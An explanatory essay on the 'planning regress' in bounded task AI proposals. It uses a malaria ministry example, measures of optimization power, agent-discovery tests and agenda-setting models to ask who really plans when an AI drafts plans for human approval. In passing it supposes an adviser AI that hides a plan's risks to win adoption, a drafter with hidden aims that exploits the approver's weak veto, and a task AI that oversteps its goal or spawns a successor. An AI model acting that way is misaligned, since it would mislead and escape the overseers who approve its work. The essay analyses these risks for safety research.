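# The planning regress: who plans when bounded AI tasks write the plan?

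## What is a bounded AI task, and who was meant to write the plan?

The planning regress is a problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. It arises for proposals in which people give an AI bounded tasks rather than open-ended goals such as "make people healthy". A bounded task is a job that the AI can complete once and for all with limited effort, resources, time and space. People decide which tasks to set and in what order. A plan is an ordered set of tasks that someone has chosen because together they should bring about a goal. If people ask an AI to write the plan, the AI takes over work that the proposal kept for them. They could try to split the plan-writing into bounded tasks too, but then someone or something has to decide how to split it, and that looks a lot like planning.

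Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote about bounded tasks in 2015 and 2016 on Arbital, a website of encyclopedia-style articles. He was writing about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which nobody had built. An AGI could learn and reason about roughly as wide a range of subjects as people can, and might become far more capable than people.

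### Genies, oracles and sovereigns

In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky defines a task-based AGI, or Task AGI, as one intended to follow "a series of human-originated orders", each of limited scope. The AGI may be very clever about carrying out an order, but somebody else decides whether the order is worth giving.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already called this kind of system a genie in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, summarises his scheme. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. An oracle only answers questions. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-range objectives. If the problem were malaria, an oracle might name the ten worst-hit villages, a genie might deliver bed nets to them and stop, and a sovereign might work against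 the disease on its own initiative for the next thirty years.

Bostrom thought the line between genies and sovereigns was a fine one, and that each type could more or less imitate the others. Yudkowsky counts oracles as a subtype of Task AGI. So we can't always tell from the labels who does the planning. Someone who asks an oracle "what should we do next?" every morning, and then does it, has something close to a sovereign whose plans are carried out by a human. At the other extreme, Arbital has an entry on an oracle that would only report whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. People might be able to build that one safely, but nobody can see how to use it to save the world, because its answers would have to fit into a plan that the oracle could not supply.

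### What makes a task bounded

"Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a bounded task, since more effort always gets a better result. Other cases are harder to spot. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* borrows one from Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. (The story is a standard one for genies. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, list it among the old tales in which a wish comes true exactly as worded and the wisher regrets it.)

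Suppose the broomstick is a machine that maximises expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. An outcome counts as 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock, and as 0 otherwise. This goal has a place, a deadline and a top score, but these don't bound the machine's effort, because a careful reasoner is never completely certain that the cauldron is full. Its camera or memory might be faulty, so another bucket of water might raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9991, and the next bucket would raise it a little more. Expected utility here equals that probability, so the machine always prefers the policy with more buckets, up to the limit of what it can carry.

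Yudkowsky's repair keeps the goal but changes the rule for choosing a policy. The machine accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95, meaning at least a 95 per cent chance that the cauldron is full enough. It can find such a policy, carry it out, and do no more. Yudkowsky acknowledges that flooding the workshop also passes this test, because the rule does not forbid excess effort or side effects. He also notes that a machine with a properly bounded goal could still contain a subprocess with no stopping point, such as one that saves memory "as far as possible".

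A bounded task need not be small. One commenter on the Arbital entry complained that "task AI" makes people think of a system without autonomy, when Yudkowsky seemed to mean an agent that may well be autonomous but stops once the result is good enough. His favourite example, in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), is an AGI that people could safely tell to paint all the cars on Earth pink. Carrying out that one order would take an enormous amount of planning.

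### Why bound the tasks at all

Yudkowsky's reasons are mostly practical. A Task AGI can consult its user before and during the work, if it notices when something is ambiguous. Its work eventually ends, and it needs only as much power as its tasks require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. It may also be easier to explain to a machine what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients than to explain everything humans value.

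Limiting an AI's power is appealing because a machine that never searches for ways to manipulate its users does not need a reliable filter for manipulative plans. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, describes this approach as "don't run the search", as opposed to running a dangerous search and making sure that it returns the right answer. He adds that good limits are harder to find than they seem. A general intelligence has no separate modules for cars and planes, so engineers could not leave its thinking about cars weak while making its thinking about planes strong. Extra power and knowledge also help with nearly any job, so the incentive to acquire them would appear throughout the system.

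The pink cars example shows that work remains even when the order is perfectly sensible. The AGI should not paint everything that might conceivably be a car, run over people on its way to the cars, or build a second AI that finishes the job and then keeps going. It also needs an abort button that stops both the AGI and any machines it has started. Yudkowsky estimated that moving from a sovereign to a Task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

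He names moral hazard as one clear disadvantage of a genie. The makers of a sovereign face temptation chiefly while they are building it, but a genie's owners face it again with every order. This is because people choose the genie's tasks, and whoever chooses them holds the power for as long as the genie works.

### Where the long-range thinking was supposed to happen

These advantages all concern how an order is carried out. They don't help much if the orders, each faithfully executed, add up to something foolish. An early version of the definition, preserved in the edit history of a copy on the discussion forum LessWrong, relied on humans to prevent that. A genie was to rely primarily on "the human ability to discern short-term strategies that achieve long-term value". The AI might give some help by describing long-term consequences to its programmers. Later edits removed this clause but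 kept the term "human orders", which eventually became "human-originated orders". Both terms leave open how the humans arrive at the orders.

Paul Christiano, a researcher working on AI systems that learn from human judgment, objected to the old clause in the comments. If fitting that clause made a system a genie, he wrote, then his own act-based agents were genies too. Arbital's *Act based agents* describes these as learning systems that focus on what their users want in the short term, as a means to the users' further ends. He also argued, as a point of logic, that the "human ability" in question had to be the ability of humans "working in concert with other genies". He called this a key fact and did not think it should be controversial.

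Yudkowsky replied that he meant a genie that implements the short-term goals its programmers have selected. It does not try to forecast what will happen a million years later; "that part is up to the humans". It also does not work out how the programmers would connect distant outcomes to near-term steps and then take those steps on their behalf. Yudkowsky thought that implementing the programmers' short-term goals would be good if they had made that connection successfully. He did not address the remark about other genies.

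Much depends on that "if". Further down Arbital's comment thread, Yudkowsky sketches a loop in which people give the genie short-term objectives, it describes its plans and their probable consequences, people check them, the genie acts, and people look at the results and make more requests. The loop is sensible, but people who have genies would surely also use them to think about what to request next. Christiano's remark seems right about what people would do. It also changes what "up to the humans" means, because some of the long-range thinking now happens inside machines whose appeal was that they did none. The old draft had already allowed some advice from the AI about consequences, so the two men may have been closer on this than the exchange suggests. Neither of them says how much advice a person can take before the order stops originating with that person.

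### An island with malaria

An invented case makes this easier to think about. The health ministry of an island wants to eliminate malaria within ten years. It has AI systems that are good at bounded tasks, and it could set them any of these:

- a mosquito survey, which ends when the ministry has a map of breeding sites and knows which insecticides still work where
- an audit of five years of clinic records, to find the cases that clinics missed or miscounted
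- a drug-supply model that forecasts how many courses of treatment each clinic will need over the next two years
- the design of a trial to compare two ways of giving preventive drugs to whole villages
- a delivery schedule for bed nets in one district
- a spraying schedule for the same district
- a screening procedure for passengers who arrive by ferry

Each of these tasks has an end, and someone can judge whether the result is good enough. The ministry could still receive excellent work on all seven and have as much malaria as before. If the spraying schedule comes before the survey, the ministry may spend the year's budget on an insecticide that the mosquitoes survive. The trial designers need the audit because the number of villages they should enrol depends on how common the disease is. The supply model depends on which drugs the trial favours. Ferry screening hardly matters while thousands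 of islanders carry the parasite, but it may matter more than anything else once almost none of them do. The plan is the list of which tasks to do and in what order.

Read literally, Yudkowsky's definition of a bounded task might also cover "Eliminate malaria from this island within ten years, with 95 per cent probability", since the order has a place, a deadline and a threshold for success. If the ministry gave this order, it would leave every decision about how to carry it out to the AI, including what to do about villagers who refuse the drugs and which other health programmes should lose their funding. The ministry sets smaller tasks because it wants to make those choices itself.

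The ministry would still have good reasons to let an AI draft the list. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders, and a ministry that picks and orders seven out of twenty candidates has about 390 million lists to choose from. An experienced epidemiologist would dismiss most of them at a glance, but the island may have only two or three such people, and they have other work. The list will also need revising. When the survey finds resistant mosquitoes in the north, the spraying, the purchasing and perhaps the trial all have to change, and they change again once the trial results arrive. *Superintelligence 15* briefly notes that human oversight in general requires somebody to be there to give instructions and consent, and that the work can become prohibitively slow if that person must fully understand every decision. Daily check-ins would take very little effort compared with rebuilding a ten-year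 programme by hand after every result.

When the ministry asks an AI to draft the plan, that AI becomes the planner, even though a six-page document due on Friday looks like a bounded task. The planner is whatever selects tasks and their order based on their expected joint effect, and writing the draft requires weighing what the tasks will do together over ten years. The ministry might try to avoid this by splitting the drafting among several AIs: one lists candidate tasks, a second estimates costs, and a third works out which tasks must come before which. Someone still has to choose those pieces and say how to combine the results. If an AI does that, it is a planner behind the plan-writing, and if the ministry splits up that AI's work too, there is another planner behind it. This series is the planning regress. It is not obvious whether it goes on for ever, stops after a step or two, or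 never really starts.

The regress might end in human judgment. At some level a minister or a committee, rather than a machine, decides what the pieces are. This is the closest to what Yudkowsky described, and Christiano objected in the same thread that the human effort required would quickly become impractical.

The regress might also end in an unbounded planner, an AI with no fixed limit on the subjects, time span or consequences it may consider. Such a planner needs nobody above it to divide up its work. Christiano's own proposal leans toward this, since his system would mostly act on its predictions of the instructions people would give. But the ministry would then have at the top the kind of machine it set bounded tasks to avoid.

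The remaining suggestion is to divide the planning. Some parts of the system generate candidate plans, and evaluators, which may be people or other AIs, score them and reject most. No single component then both devises the ten-year plan and decides that the island will follow it. Whether this ends the regress depends on how much of planning is choosing between plans, and on who picks the evaluators.

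## If an AI drafts the plan and a person approves it, who is the planner?

Suppose the ministry's AI drafts a six-page plan, and the health minister reads and signs it. A critic might call the AI the real planner and the signature a formality. A defender would answer that the minister asked for the plan, could have refused it, and will take the blame if it fails. Both may be right, because they seem to mean different things by "planner".

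### Counting the plans that each of them rules out

The critic probably has in mind that the AI did most of the choosing. Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a blog post about how strongly a process steers towards the outcomes it prefers. The calculation needs a preference ordering over outcomes and some measure of how large the set of outcomes is, which for a finite set can be a simple count. If there are N possible outcomes, and only M of them are at least as good as the one that the process achieved, its optimization power is

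$$\log_2 \frac{N}{M} \text{ bits.}$$

Each additional bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, so an outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits. Yudkowsky extends the idea to plans, which we can rank by expected utility.

Suppose the ministry's AI narrows 2^20 possible plans, roughly a million, to the best four, and the minister picks the best of those. Going from 2^20 plans to 2^2 is 18 bits of selection by the AI, and going from four to one is 2 bits by the minister.

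The person approving the plan may see only one draft instead of a menu. If she would approve 90 per cent of the drafts the AI might send, her approval contributes log2(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. Sending drafts back doesn't raise this figure, because the draft she finally approves has still only met a standard that nine in ten would meet. To match the 18 bits the AI contributes by rejection alone, she would have to approve only about one draft in 262,000.

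So the drafter's share is much larger by this count, but the margin depends on which set of lists we start from. If we assume instead that the AI started from all 390 million lists the ministry could make from its twenty candidate tasks, its share rises from 18 bits to about 26.5, even though the four plans it delivered and the minister's choice are the same. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post complained that the figure seemed to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later post on LessWrong, raises a similar doubt about what counts as a random try.

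Yudkowsky partly anticipated this when he noted that people give little credit for solutions that look obvious to them, so they tend to measure a solution against a base level of intelligence rather than random noise. If our baseline is what the island's own epidemiologist would have drafted in an afternoon, the AI's 18 bits might shrink to three or four. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such measures, makes the baseline explicit as a "default distribution", meaning what we would expect to happen if we did nothing or took a default action. This makes the number better defined, but someone still has to choose the default.

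Bits also don't measure how important a choice is. The measure uses ranks, so it ignores how much worse the next plan down would be. Yudkowsky's post describes a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes one bit. The island's four plans might differ only in whether health workers keep pressing villagers who refuse the drugs and whether the money comes out of childhood vaccination. The minister contributes just two bits by answering those two yes-or-no questions, though islanders will argue about them for years. The AI's 18 bits may have gone mostly to choosing the order in which trucks visit villages.

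It also matters whose preference ordering we use. An AI that drew four plans at random would have discarded just as many as before but optimised nothing. An AI that ranked the plans by how much they earn a particular drug company would have done 18 bits of selection, all for the company's benefit. The minister can also do some of the selection herself before the drafting starts. The single sentence "Take no money from vaccination" provides 3.3 bits if it excludes nine plans in ten, which is more than her choice from the menu provides.

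### Who would choose differently if the facts were different

A better test might be how the plan depends on the world. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

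Their simplest example of an agent is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9 and to the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Going right therefore finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left 30 per cent. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it starts going left, which shows that its choice depends on what its choices bring about.

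Kenton and colleagues define agents rather than planners, but we can apply their test to planners. The planner would be whichever part of the ministry's arrangement would choose different tasks, or order them differently, if the tasks had different effects. Suppose the mosquito survey finds insecticide resistance in the north, and the ministry tells only the AI or only the person approving the plan.

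If only the AI is told the news, it should rewrite the spraying schedule. If the minister then signs the new draft as readily as she would have signed the old one, the plan depends on the mosquitoes only through the AI. If only the minister is told, the AI keeps proposing the useless insecticide, and the plan changes only if she sends the draft back. A minister who does so also passes the test, at least in part. But she adapts only her decision to approve or reject the draft, and someone still has to work out what should replace the spraying.

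Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed of a change. A minister who learns about malaria only from the AI's drafts can't adapt to anything the drafts omit. That is a defect in her briefing, which the ministry can fix by also sending her the survey.

Without the repair, her position resembles that of the "actor" in another of their examples. In reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, designers sometimes split the work between an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward for each. Kenton and colleagues model an actor whose only objective is to follow the critic's advice. When actions start to have different effects, the critic revises its predictions, and the actor responds only to the revised predictions. Their method classifies both as agents with separate objectives. They warn against treating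 the critic as the only agent. Because its objective is accuracy, the system would then not seem to be trying to influence the world, although the actor and critic together plainly are. Similarly, if a drafter's sole objective is an accurate forecast and the minister signs whatever scores highest, the two together could influence the island as strongly as an AI with its own plans for it.

The test can also place the planning outside both the AI and the person. A thermostat would not adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent by itself. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. They treat most policies learned by reinforcement learning the same way, since those policies stop changing when training ends. An AI that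 reads the survey and revises the plan seems to do better than the thermostat. But if it produces the same ten-year programme whatever an island's survey contains, the planning happened earlier, wherever that programme was devised.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which builds on the same idea as Kenton and colleagues' test, objects that they leave a basic notion undefined. Their test needs "mechanism" variables, which fix how the ordinary variables depend on one another. A modeller can write essentially the same causal model with or without these variables, and the test finds an agent in one version but not the other. The paper also describes the test as theoretical and not something to apply in practice.

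Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a real decision is missing from the model, their method labels whatever that decision directly affects as a decision. So if the ministry's chart shows the minister's signature but omits the drafter, the method will label the signature as the decision. An informal version of the test is still usable. In a rehearsal, the ministry could put an altered survey result into one party's briefing and see what happens to the plan.

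### The person who sets the goal

A defender of the arrangement won't find either test very convincing. The minister decided that the island should eliminate malaria, she can refuse any draft, and tomorrow she could decide to spend the money on clean water instead. That authority surely matters to whether she is the planner.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects people to keep authority over strategic decisions even when AI systems are much better at strategy. His report, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single agent. He grants that in missile guidance or financial trading, where fractions of a second matter, competition will push people to let machines decide. Strategy is slower, and the quality of a strategic decision matters more than its speed. American nuclear strategy, for example,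 allows for extremely fast strikes, but people planned and revised it over decades. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so Drexler sees little pressure to hand over the choice. A leader in a hurry could scan the options and choose by instinct.

That leader is in the same position as the minister in the earlier calculation, whose choice supplied two bits. Drexler doesn't see this as a problem because he assumes that the options are good. His argument shows that someone can keep authority while doing very little of the selecting, but it doesn't show that the leader is planning anything.

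owencb (2024), in *Decomposing Agency*, gives a vocabulary for this. The essay, published on LessWrong, separates four things that we expect an agent to have: goals, the ability to act, an understanding of the situation, and planning capacity, which is the ability to choose actions that will further the goals. Human beings come with all four, but different parties can supply them. A coach supplies planning for a client who has the goals and describes the situation. A company's board plans for a legal entity that has a goal, shareholder value, and no mind at all. People can also plan for goals they don't share, as when someone works out how a burglar would get into a house.

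So a system might supply useful plans for its user's goals without having goals of its own. In the essay's terms, the AI on the island supplies planning capacity and the minister supplies the goal. We can call the AI the planner and the minister the person in charge, and both the critic and the defender can accept that description.

But owencb acknowledges that developers might find it hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it aims, and that users might suspect the developers of secretly adding their own. If the drafter does have aims, the minister's main protection is her power to refuse.

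### What the power to refuse is worth

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models almost exactly this situation. A public body alone may propose a budget, which voters then accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law has fixed in advance. The paper calls this body the agenda setter and assumes that it knows the voters' preferences and wants the largest budget it can get.

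Suppose the minister takes the place of the voters. She thinks the island should spend 50 million a year on malaria, and she dislikes a plan more the further it is from 50 in either direction. (Romer and Rosenthal don't need her to dislike overspending and underspending equally, but assuming so simplifies the arithmetic.) If she refuses the draft, spending stays at 20 million, so she will accept anything from 20 to 80. A drafter that wants the largest budget will propose 80, and she will approve it. If refusal instead meant no malaria programme at all, the fallback would be 0, and she would accept anything up to 100.

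In general, for a fallback s below the minister's ideal m, the highest budget that she will accept is

$$2m - s.$$

Each million cut from the fallback lets the drafter obtain a million more. If the fallback is already 50, the drafter can't get anything extra. When the drafter asks for the most the approver will accept, she ends up no better off than if she had used her veto.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In their model, the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend on the new one. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, the best size for a new bridge does not depend on how bad the old one is, provided the new one is worth building. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department in their model can obtain a budget that every voter would like to cut.

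"Zero-base" budgeting is a reform that would make government programmes justify their spending from nothing every few years. Romer and Rosenthal thought that keeping some funding in place when a proposed budget is rejected would often control spending better. If refusal means that a badly needed programme disappears, the agency that proposes its budget gains power, especially when an overworked committee has little time to examine the proposal. The same advice would suit the ministry. If last year's programme continues automatically whenever the minister rejects a draft, she is freer to reject drafts.

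All of this is theory. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing it on school budgets in Oregon, where a district's fallback depended on its finances in 1916, but they were still developing the test when they published. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) also suggests that control over the agenda alone can sometimes determine what a group decides, but adds that nobody yet knew how wide a range of circumstances this applied to.

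More recently, *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) put language models into a game of this type. One model makes the sole final offer, three representatives vote on it, and a fallback applies if the offer fails. In one version, the plan with the highest payoff for the proposer benefits two constituencies at the expense of the third. Two compromises would leave everyone better off than the fallback, but one gives the proposer less than the other. If the vote must be unanimous, the third constituency's representative can block the first plan by voting in that constituency's interest, but can't make the proposer offer the compromise that gives the proposer less. Each representative favoured its own constituency because the experimenters instructed it to maximise that constituency's payoff.

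The setter's power depends on what Romer and Rosenthal call barriers to entry, which keep anyone else from making a proposal. The minister can weaken these barriers by asking a second AI for a rival draft or by replacing a paragraph with her own. (Drexler emphasizes rival proposals in his later open agency model, in which separate systems propose and judge plans.) But she needs enough time to do this. If a new draft takes a month and the rains arrive in three weeks, the first draft is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, even if nobody intended it to be.

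### Advice that gains nothing from being accepted

Romer and Rosenthal's result depends on the proposer wanting something different from what the voters want. Drexler argues that an AI adviser need not differ from its client in this way. He distinguishes advice meant to produce a result from advice meant to be what would produce the best result if the client followed it.

In a hypothetical case, an AI can send a minister one of two draft plans. Draft A would save 1,000 lives if adopted, but there is only a 40 per cent chance that she would adopt it. Draft B would save 700 lives, and there is a 90 per cent chance that she would adopt it. If refusal saves nobody, an AI that maximises expected lives saved sends her B, because B's expected total is 630 and A's is 400. It could do better still by making her more likely to adopt A, for instance by hiding A's risks. An AI that maximises lives saved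 on the assumption that she adopts the draft compares 1,000 with 700 and sends her A. The chance of acceptance doesn't enter its calculation, so it gains nothing by manipulating her.

This second type of drafter, working to the minister's own preferences, also ignores the fallback. It would propose 50 million whether refusal meant 20 million or nothing. One drawback is that it may keep sending her excellent plans that she will never sign. Drexler would have the adviser offer a set of options with different costs, benefits and risks, none worse than another on every count, and let the client choose.

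The adviser has to predict what would happen if the ministry adopted the plan now, which can differ from what happened when ministries chose to adopt similar plans. Suppose developers estimate the value of ambitious plans from past cases in which ministries adopted them. If ministries tend to adopt such plans only in years when money is plentiful and the malaria season is mild, the plans will look better than they are.

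Drexler sees a larger problem in the market for advice. If firms compete to sell advice, and clients buy the advice that appeals to them most, the market rewards seductive advice, much as it rewards false news stories that attract attention. Training could have a similar effect. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that aims at the clicks predicted by a model of its user. One of them, Tom Everitt, had proposed this design in earlier work with other colleagues, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the developers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change what the system recommends, so its influence on people is arguably goal-directed after all. The same worry would apply to an AI trained on which drafts past ministers signed.

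Even an adviser with no interest in having its advice accepted can have the wrong goal. Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter may be a school superintendent who sincerely believes that the community needs better schools, and who therefore values each extra dollar for schools more than the voters do. An AI ordered to "eliminate malaria within ten years" is in a similar position. Its instructions don't cover maternity wards, which the minister has to fund from the same budget. Drexler's rule would stop the AI from manipulating her into a malaria programme that leaves the wards short of money, but not from recommending one because it serves the goal it was given. He acknowledges that avoiding such options depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. The minister therefore still has a lot to check, and how well people do this is a question for experiments.

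### The planner in the planning regress

If "planner" means whoever rules out the most alternatives, the AI is usually the planner. The minister is the planner if the word means whoever sets the goal and can reject the plan, though a bad fallback can make her the planner in little more than name. Under the test of adaptation, the answer depends on how much each knows and how each would respond to the news about the mosquitoes.

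The planning regress is mainly about this last kind of planner, because something that would select the same tasks whatever their effects isn't weighing what the tasks will do together. Even if the minister sets the goal and keeps her veto, something still has to do this weighing to work out that the survey comes before the spraying.

Counting bits could also make the regress look easier to escape than it is. Suppose the ministry spreads the drafting over six AIs, and each contributes 3 of the 18 bits. Each then does only as much selecting as a person who picks one item from a list of eight, and none looks much like a planner. But somebody had to decide which six lists to make and how to combine the picks, and a sensible choice of lists depends on how the tasks affect one another.

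## Does splitting the plan-writing require an endless series of planners?

Written out as premises, the planning regress goes like this:

1. The island needs a ten-year plan. Writing it is planning, since it means weighing what the tasks will do together.
2. The ministry never gives a whole piece of planning to one planner. It always divides the work into bounded tasks.
3. Every division of planning needs a plan of its own, which says what the pieces are and how to combine the results. Some planner has to write that plan separately and beforehand.

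Suppose the ministry again splits the drafting among three AIs, which list the tasks, estimate their costs and put them in order. Someone must first write a plan for this split (premise 3), and no single planner may write it (premise 2). The ministry therefore divides that job too, perhaps between an AI that suggests ways to divide the drafting and another that checks whether the pieces cover everything. That division also needs a plan, which must be divided in turn, and so on without end. Since each plan has to exist before the one below it can be written, the drafting never starts.

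*Proto Regress Argument Schemas* (Wieland, 2010) sets out general forms for arguments like this. In one, a solution to a problem works only if someone first solves another, similar problem. In another, the premises produce an endless series that contradicts something else we accept, so at least one premise must be false. Here, we accept that ministries do finish plans, often with the work divided among dozens of people. We can't tell from the argument alone which premise is false.

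Premise 2 is a policy that the ministry could drop. A person or a single powerful AI could do one whole piece of planning, and the series would stop there. But premise 3 can fail even if the ministry keeps its policy. The ministry may have a standard form that splits every health programme into tasks, costs and a timetable. Someone designed the form years ago, and nobody has to design it again for malaria. Or the costing AI may start by costing the bed nets, find that transport costs depend on the season, and hand transport to another AI. It would then have divided the work while doing it, without an earlier document on how to divide it.

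The same rule can also be used at every level. "If the job takes more than a day, split it by district or by year; otherwise do it" applies to the pieces and to their pieces, so ten rounds of splitting need no more rules than one round. Programs that call an AI repeatedly on ever smaller parts of a job work roughly like this. None of this guarantees a good split, but it shows that a split doesn't always need a separate, earlier plan.

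### Ryle on planning to plan

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, used the same form of argument against a theory about people, which he called the intellectualist legend. According to this theory, people act intelligently only if they first consider the right rule and then carry it out. A chef, for example, would have to recite the recipe to himself before cooking. Ryle pointed out that people can also consider rules well or badly. If doing anything well required considering a rule first, considering that rule well would require considering another one, and nobody would ever get started.

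The problem arises both in choosing a maxim and in applying it. A man about to rescue a swimmer could recall any of thousands of maxims, including a cooking recipe, and it takes good sense to think of the relevant one. Maxims are also general, so a soldier may endorse every strategic principle in Clausewitz and still not know how to apply them. Both difficulties would arise on the island. An AI that lists candidate tasks has to leave out irrelevant ones, such as the new airport. A handbook may advise surveying before spraying, but someone has to judge whether last year's survey, which skipped the north, is good enough.

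Ryle granted that people often plan before acting, and that a chess player may need time to do so. But he rejected the idea that an action gets all its intelligence from the planning that came before it. What distinguishes sensible operations from silly ones, he wrote, is "not their parentage but their procedure". People could spot fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning, and a witty person can make good jokes without a recipe for them.

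This is a good reply to premise 3, since a person or an AI may divide the drafting well without following a plan for dividing it. But it gives no reason to think that whoever does so is simple. The wit who can't explain his jokes is still very good at making them. If the series stops at an AI that can divide a ten-year programme sensibly without instructions, that AI has much of the ability the ministry had hoped to do without.

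The standard form is different because, if it happens to split malaria programmes well, the credit belongs to its designer. Ryle similarly remarked that we don't call a clock intelligent for keeping good time, and reserve the word for the people responsible for the clock.

### Agents that get simpler

In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested how this kind of series could end. His regress concerned inner agents. If we explain how a person sees by supposing a little viewer inside the head, we then have to explain how the viewer sees. Dennett replied that the series is finite if each agent is simpler than the one it serves. The viewer can be a team whose members have narrower jobs, and each member can be a team with still narrower ones, until the jobs are so simple that a mechanism without any understanding could do them.

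Instead of asking one AI to order its seven tasks, the ministry could ask separate yes-or-no questions about whether one particular task needs the result of another. There are 42 such questions, because each of the seven tasks might need any of the other six. A clerk can then build the order by a fixed rule, repeatedly adding any remaining task whose prerequisites are already on the list. The survey comes before the spraying, and the audit before the trial, though nobody who answered a question had to think about the whole programme.

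For this to work, "simpler" must have a definite meaning. The series ends if the tasks keep shrinking and there is a base case, a size at which the splitting stops and someone does the job directly. Without a base case, the shrinking could go on forever, just as a length can be halved endlessly. A ten-year programme has about 520 weeks, so ten halvings bring every piece below one week.

It is less clear that Dennett's reply answers the argument about planners. His agents get simpler as the whole is divided into parts, but the planning regress runs from the parts up to whoever chose them, and the chooser's job may not be any easier. On the island, someone had to decide that 42 questions about pairs would settle the order, and they don't quite settle it. Ferry screening needs no other task's result, so the clerk could put it first, but it is worth the money only after nets, spraying and drugs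 have together brought infections down. The planner has to know roughly how the whole programme works to notice this.

### Deciding how to decide

Economists met a similar difficulty when they tried to include the effort of thinking in their models. According to *Cognitive Economics*, a post on the economist's blog Supply Side Liberal, Conlisk (1996) emphasised in *Why Bounded Rationality?* that working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always strictly harder than making the decision itself. The post adds that, without this regress, a substantial share of applied economic theory might include the effort of thinking.

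Philosophers treat it as a question about reasons. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, starts from everyday worries such as "Have I worked out enough alternatives?" and "Which decision rule should I apply?" Answering them takes further decisions, which raise the same worries again. People do stop at some point, and for Lin the problem is to explain what makes it rational to stop. (Whether there is a problem at all is also in question: it is the subtitle of Holly Smith's *Deciding How to Decide* (1991).)

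Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) gives the most mathematical treatment of the regress. It quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Standard theory requires this person to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

In Lipman's own example, someone can take either $100 or a sum that is nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. He has all the information he needs but still doesn't know which to take. He could also test the number on a computer, so he has more than two options. If he doesn't know whether his computer can do the test, he has further options for finding that out, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each new set of options brings new uncertainty, which leads to more options.

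Lipman asks whether a complete description of this person's situation exists. Let U(O) stand for everything the person is unsure about in a set of options O, and let D give all the options available for dealing with that uncertainty, including acting without further thought. A complete description needs a set of options for which

$$O = D(U(O)).$$

Adding every way of thinking about these options then produces no new options. Lipman proves that such a set of options, called a fixed point, exists.

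In general, new procedures can still turn up after any finite number of rounds, and even after all the finite rounds are combined. For example, a procedure might begin with a calculation from round one, continue with one that first became possible in round two, then one from round three, and so on. This procedure doesn't belong to any finite round, so combining those rounds leaves it out. Lipman therefore continues the construction into rounds that come after all the finite ones, which set theorists call transfinite, and shows that at some stage nothing new turns up.

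The proof assumes very little about what the person believes, but adding new options must not change how he sees the old ones. Lipman restricts calculations more tightly, with a fixed limit, which may be infinite, on how many of the separate sources of uncertainty a single calculation can draw on. If calculations could answer any question about the uncertainty, there would be too many for any description of the uncertainty to cover, and no fixed point would exist. The finite rounds taken together are enough if this limit is finite, each calculation has finitely many possible results, and there is a maximum number of steps.

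This theorem would be of little use to a ministry, because the proof shows that a fixed point exists without showing how to construct one. Lipman also stresses that the economist, not the person in the model, works through the levels, in order to find a model with nothing missing. Lipman wants to answer the objection that it is inconsistent to assume that people reason imperfectly but choose the best way to reason. In the completed model, the options include every way of thinking harder, so we can assume that the person picks whatever seems best to him.

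What seems best may still be a mistake. Lipman notes too that no procedure in the model can resolve the uncertainty about itself. And the fixed point describes one chooser who faces the options at every level at once, which is hardly what the ministry hoped to find at the end of its series. (Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, takes up a related regress, in which people are unsure which decision theory is right and then unsure which theory should settle that.)

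In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that limits like Lipman's have much to do with the problems people face. He argues that the effort needed to solve each higher problem rises rapidly, while the benefit of going up another level soon shrinks. He also rejects Jon Elster's suggestion that at some level people should stop deliberating and settle for a good enough option. Someone still has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to look at the options. For example, Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling machine can stop at a 95 per cent chance of success only because somebody chose that threshold.

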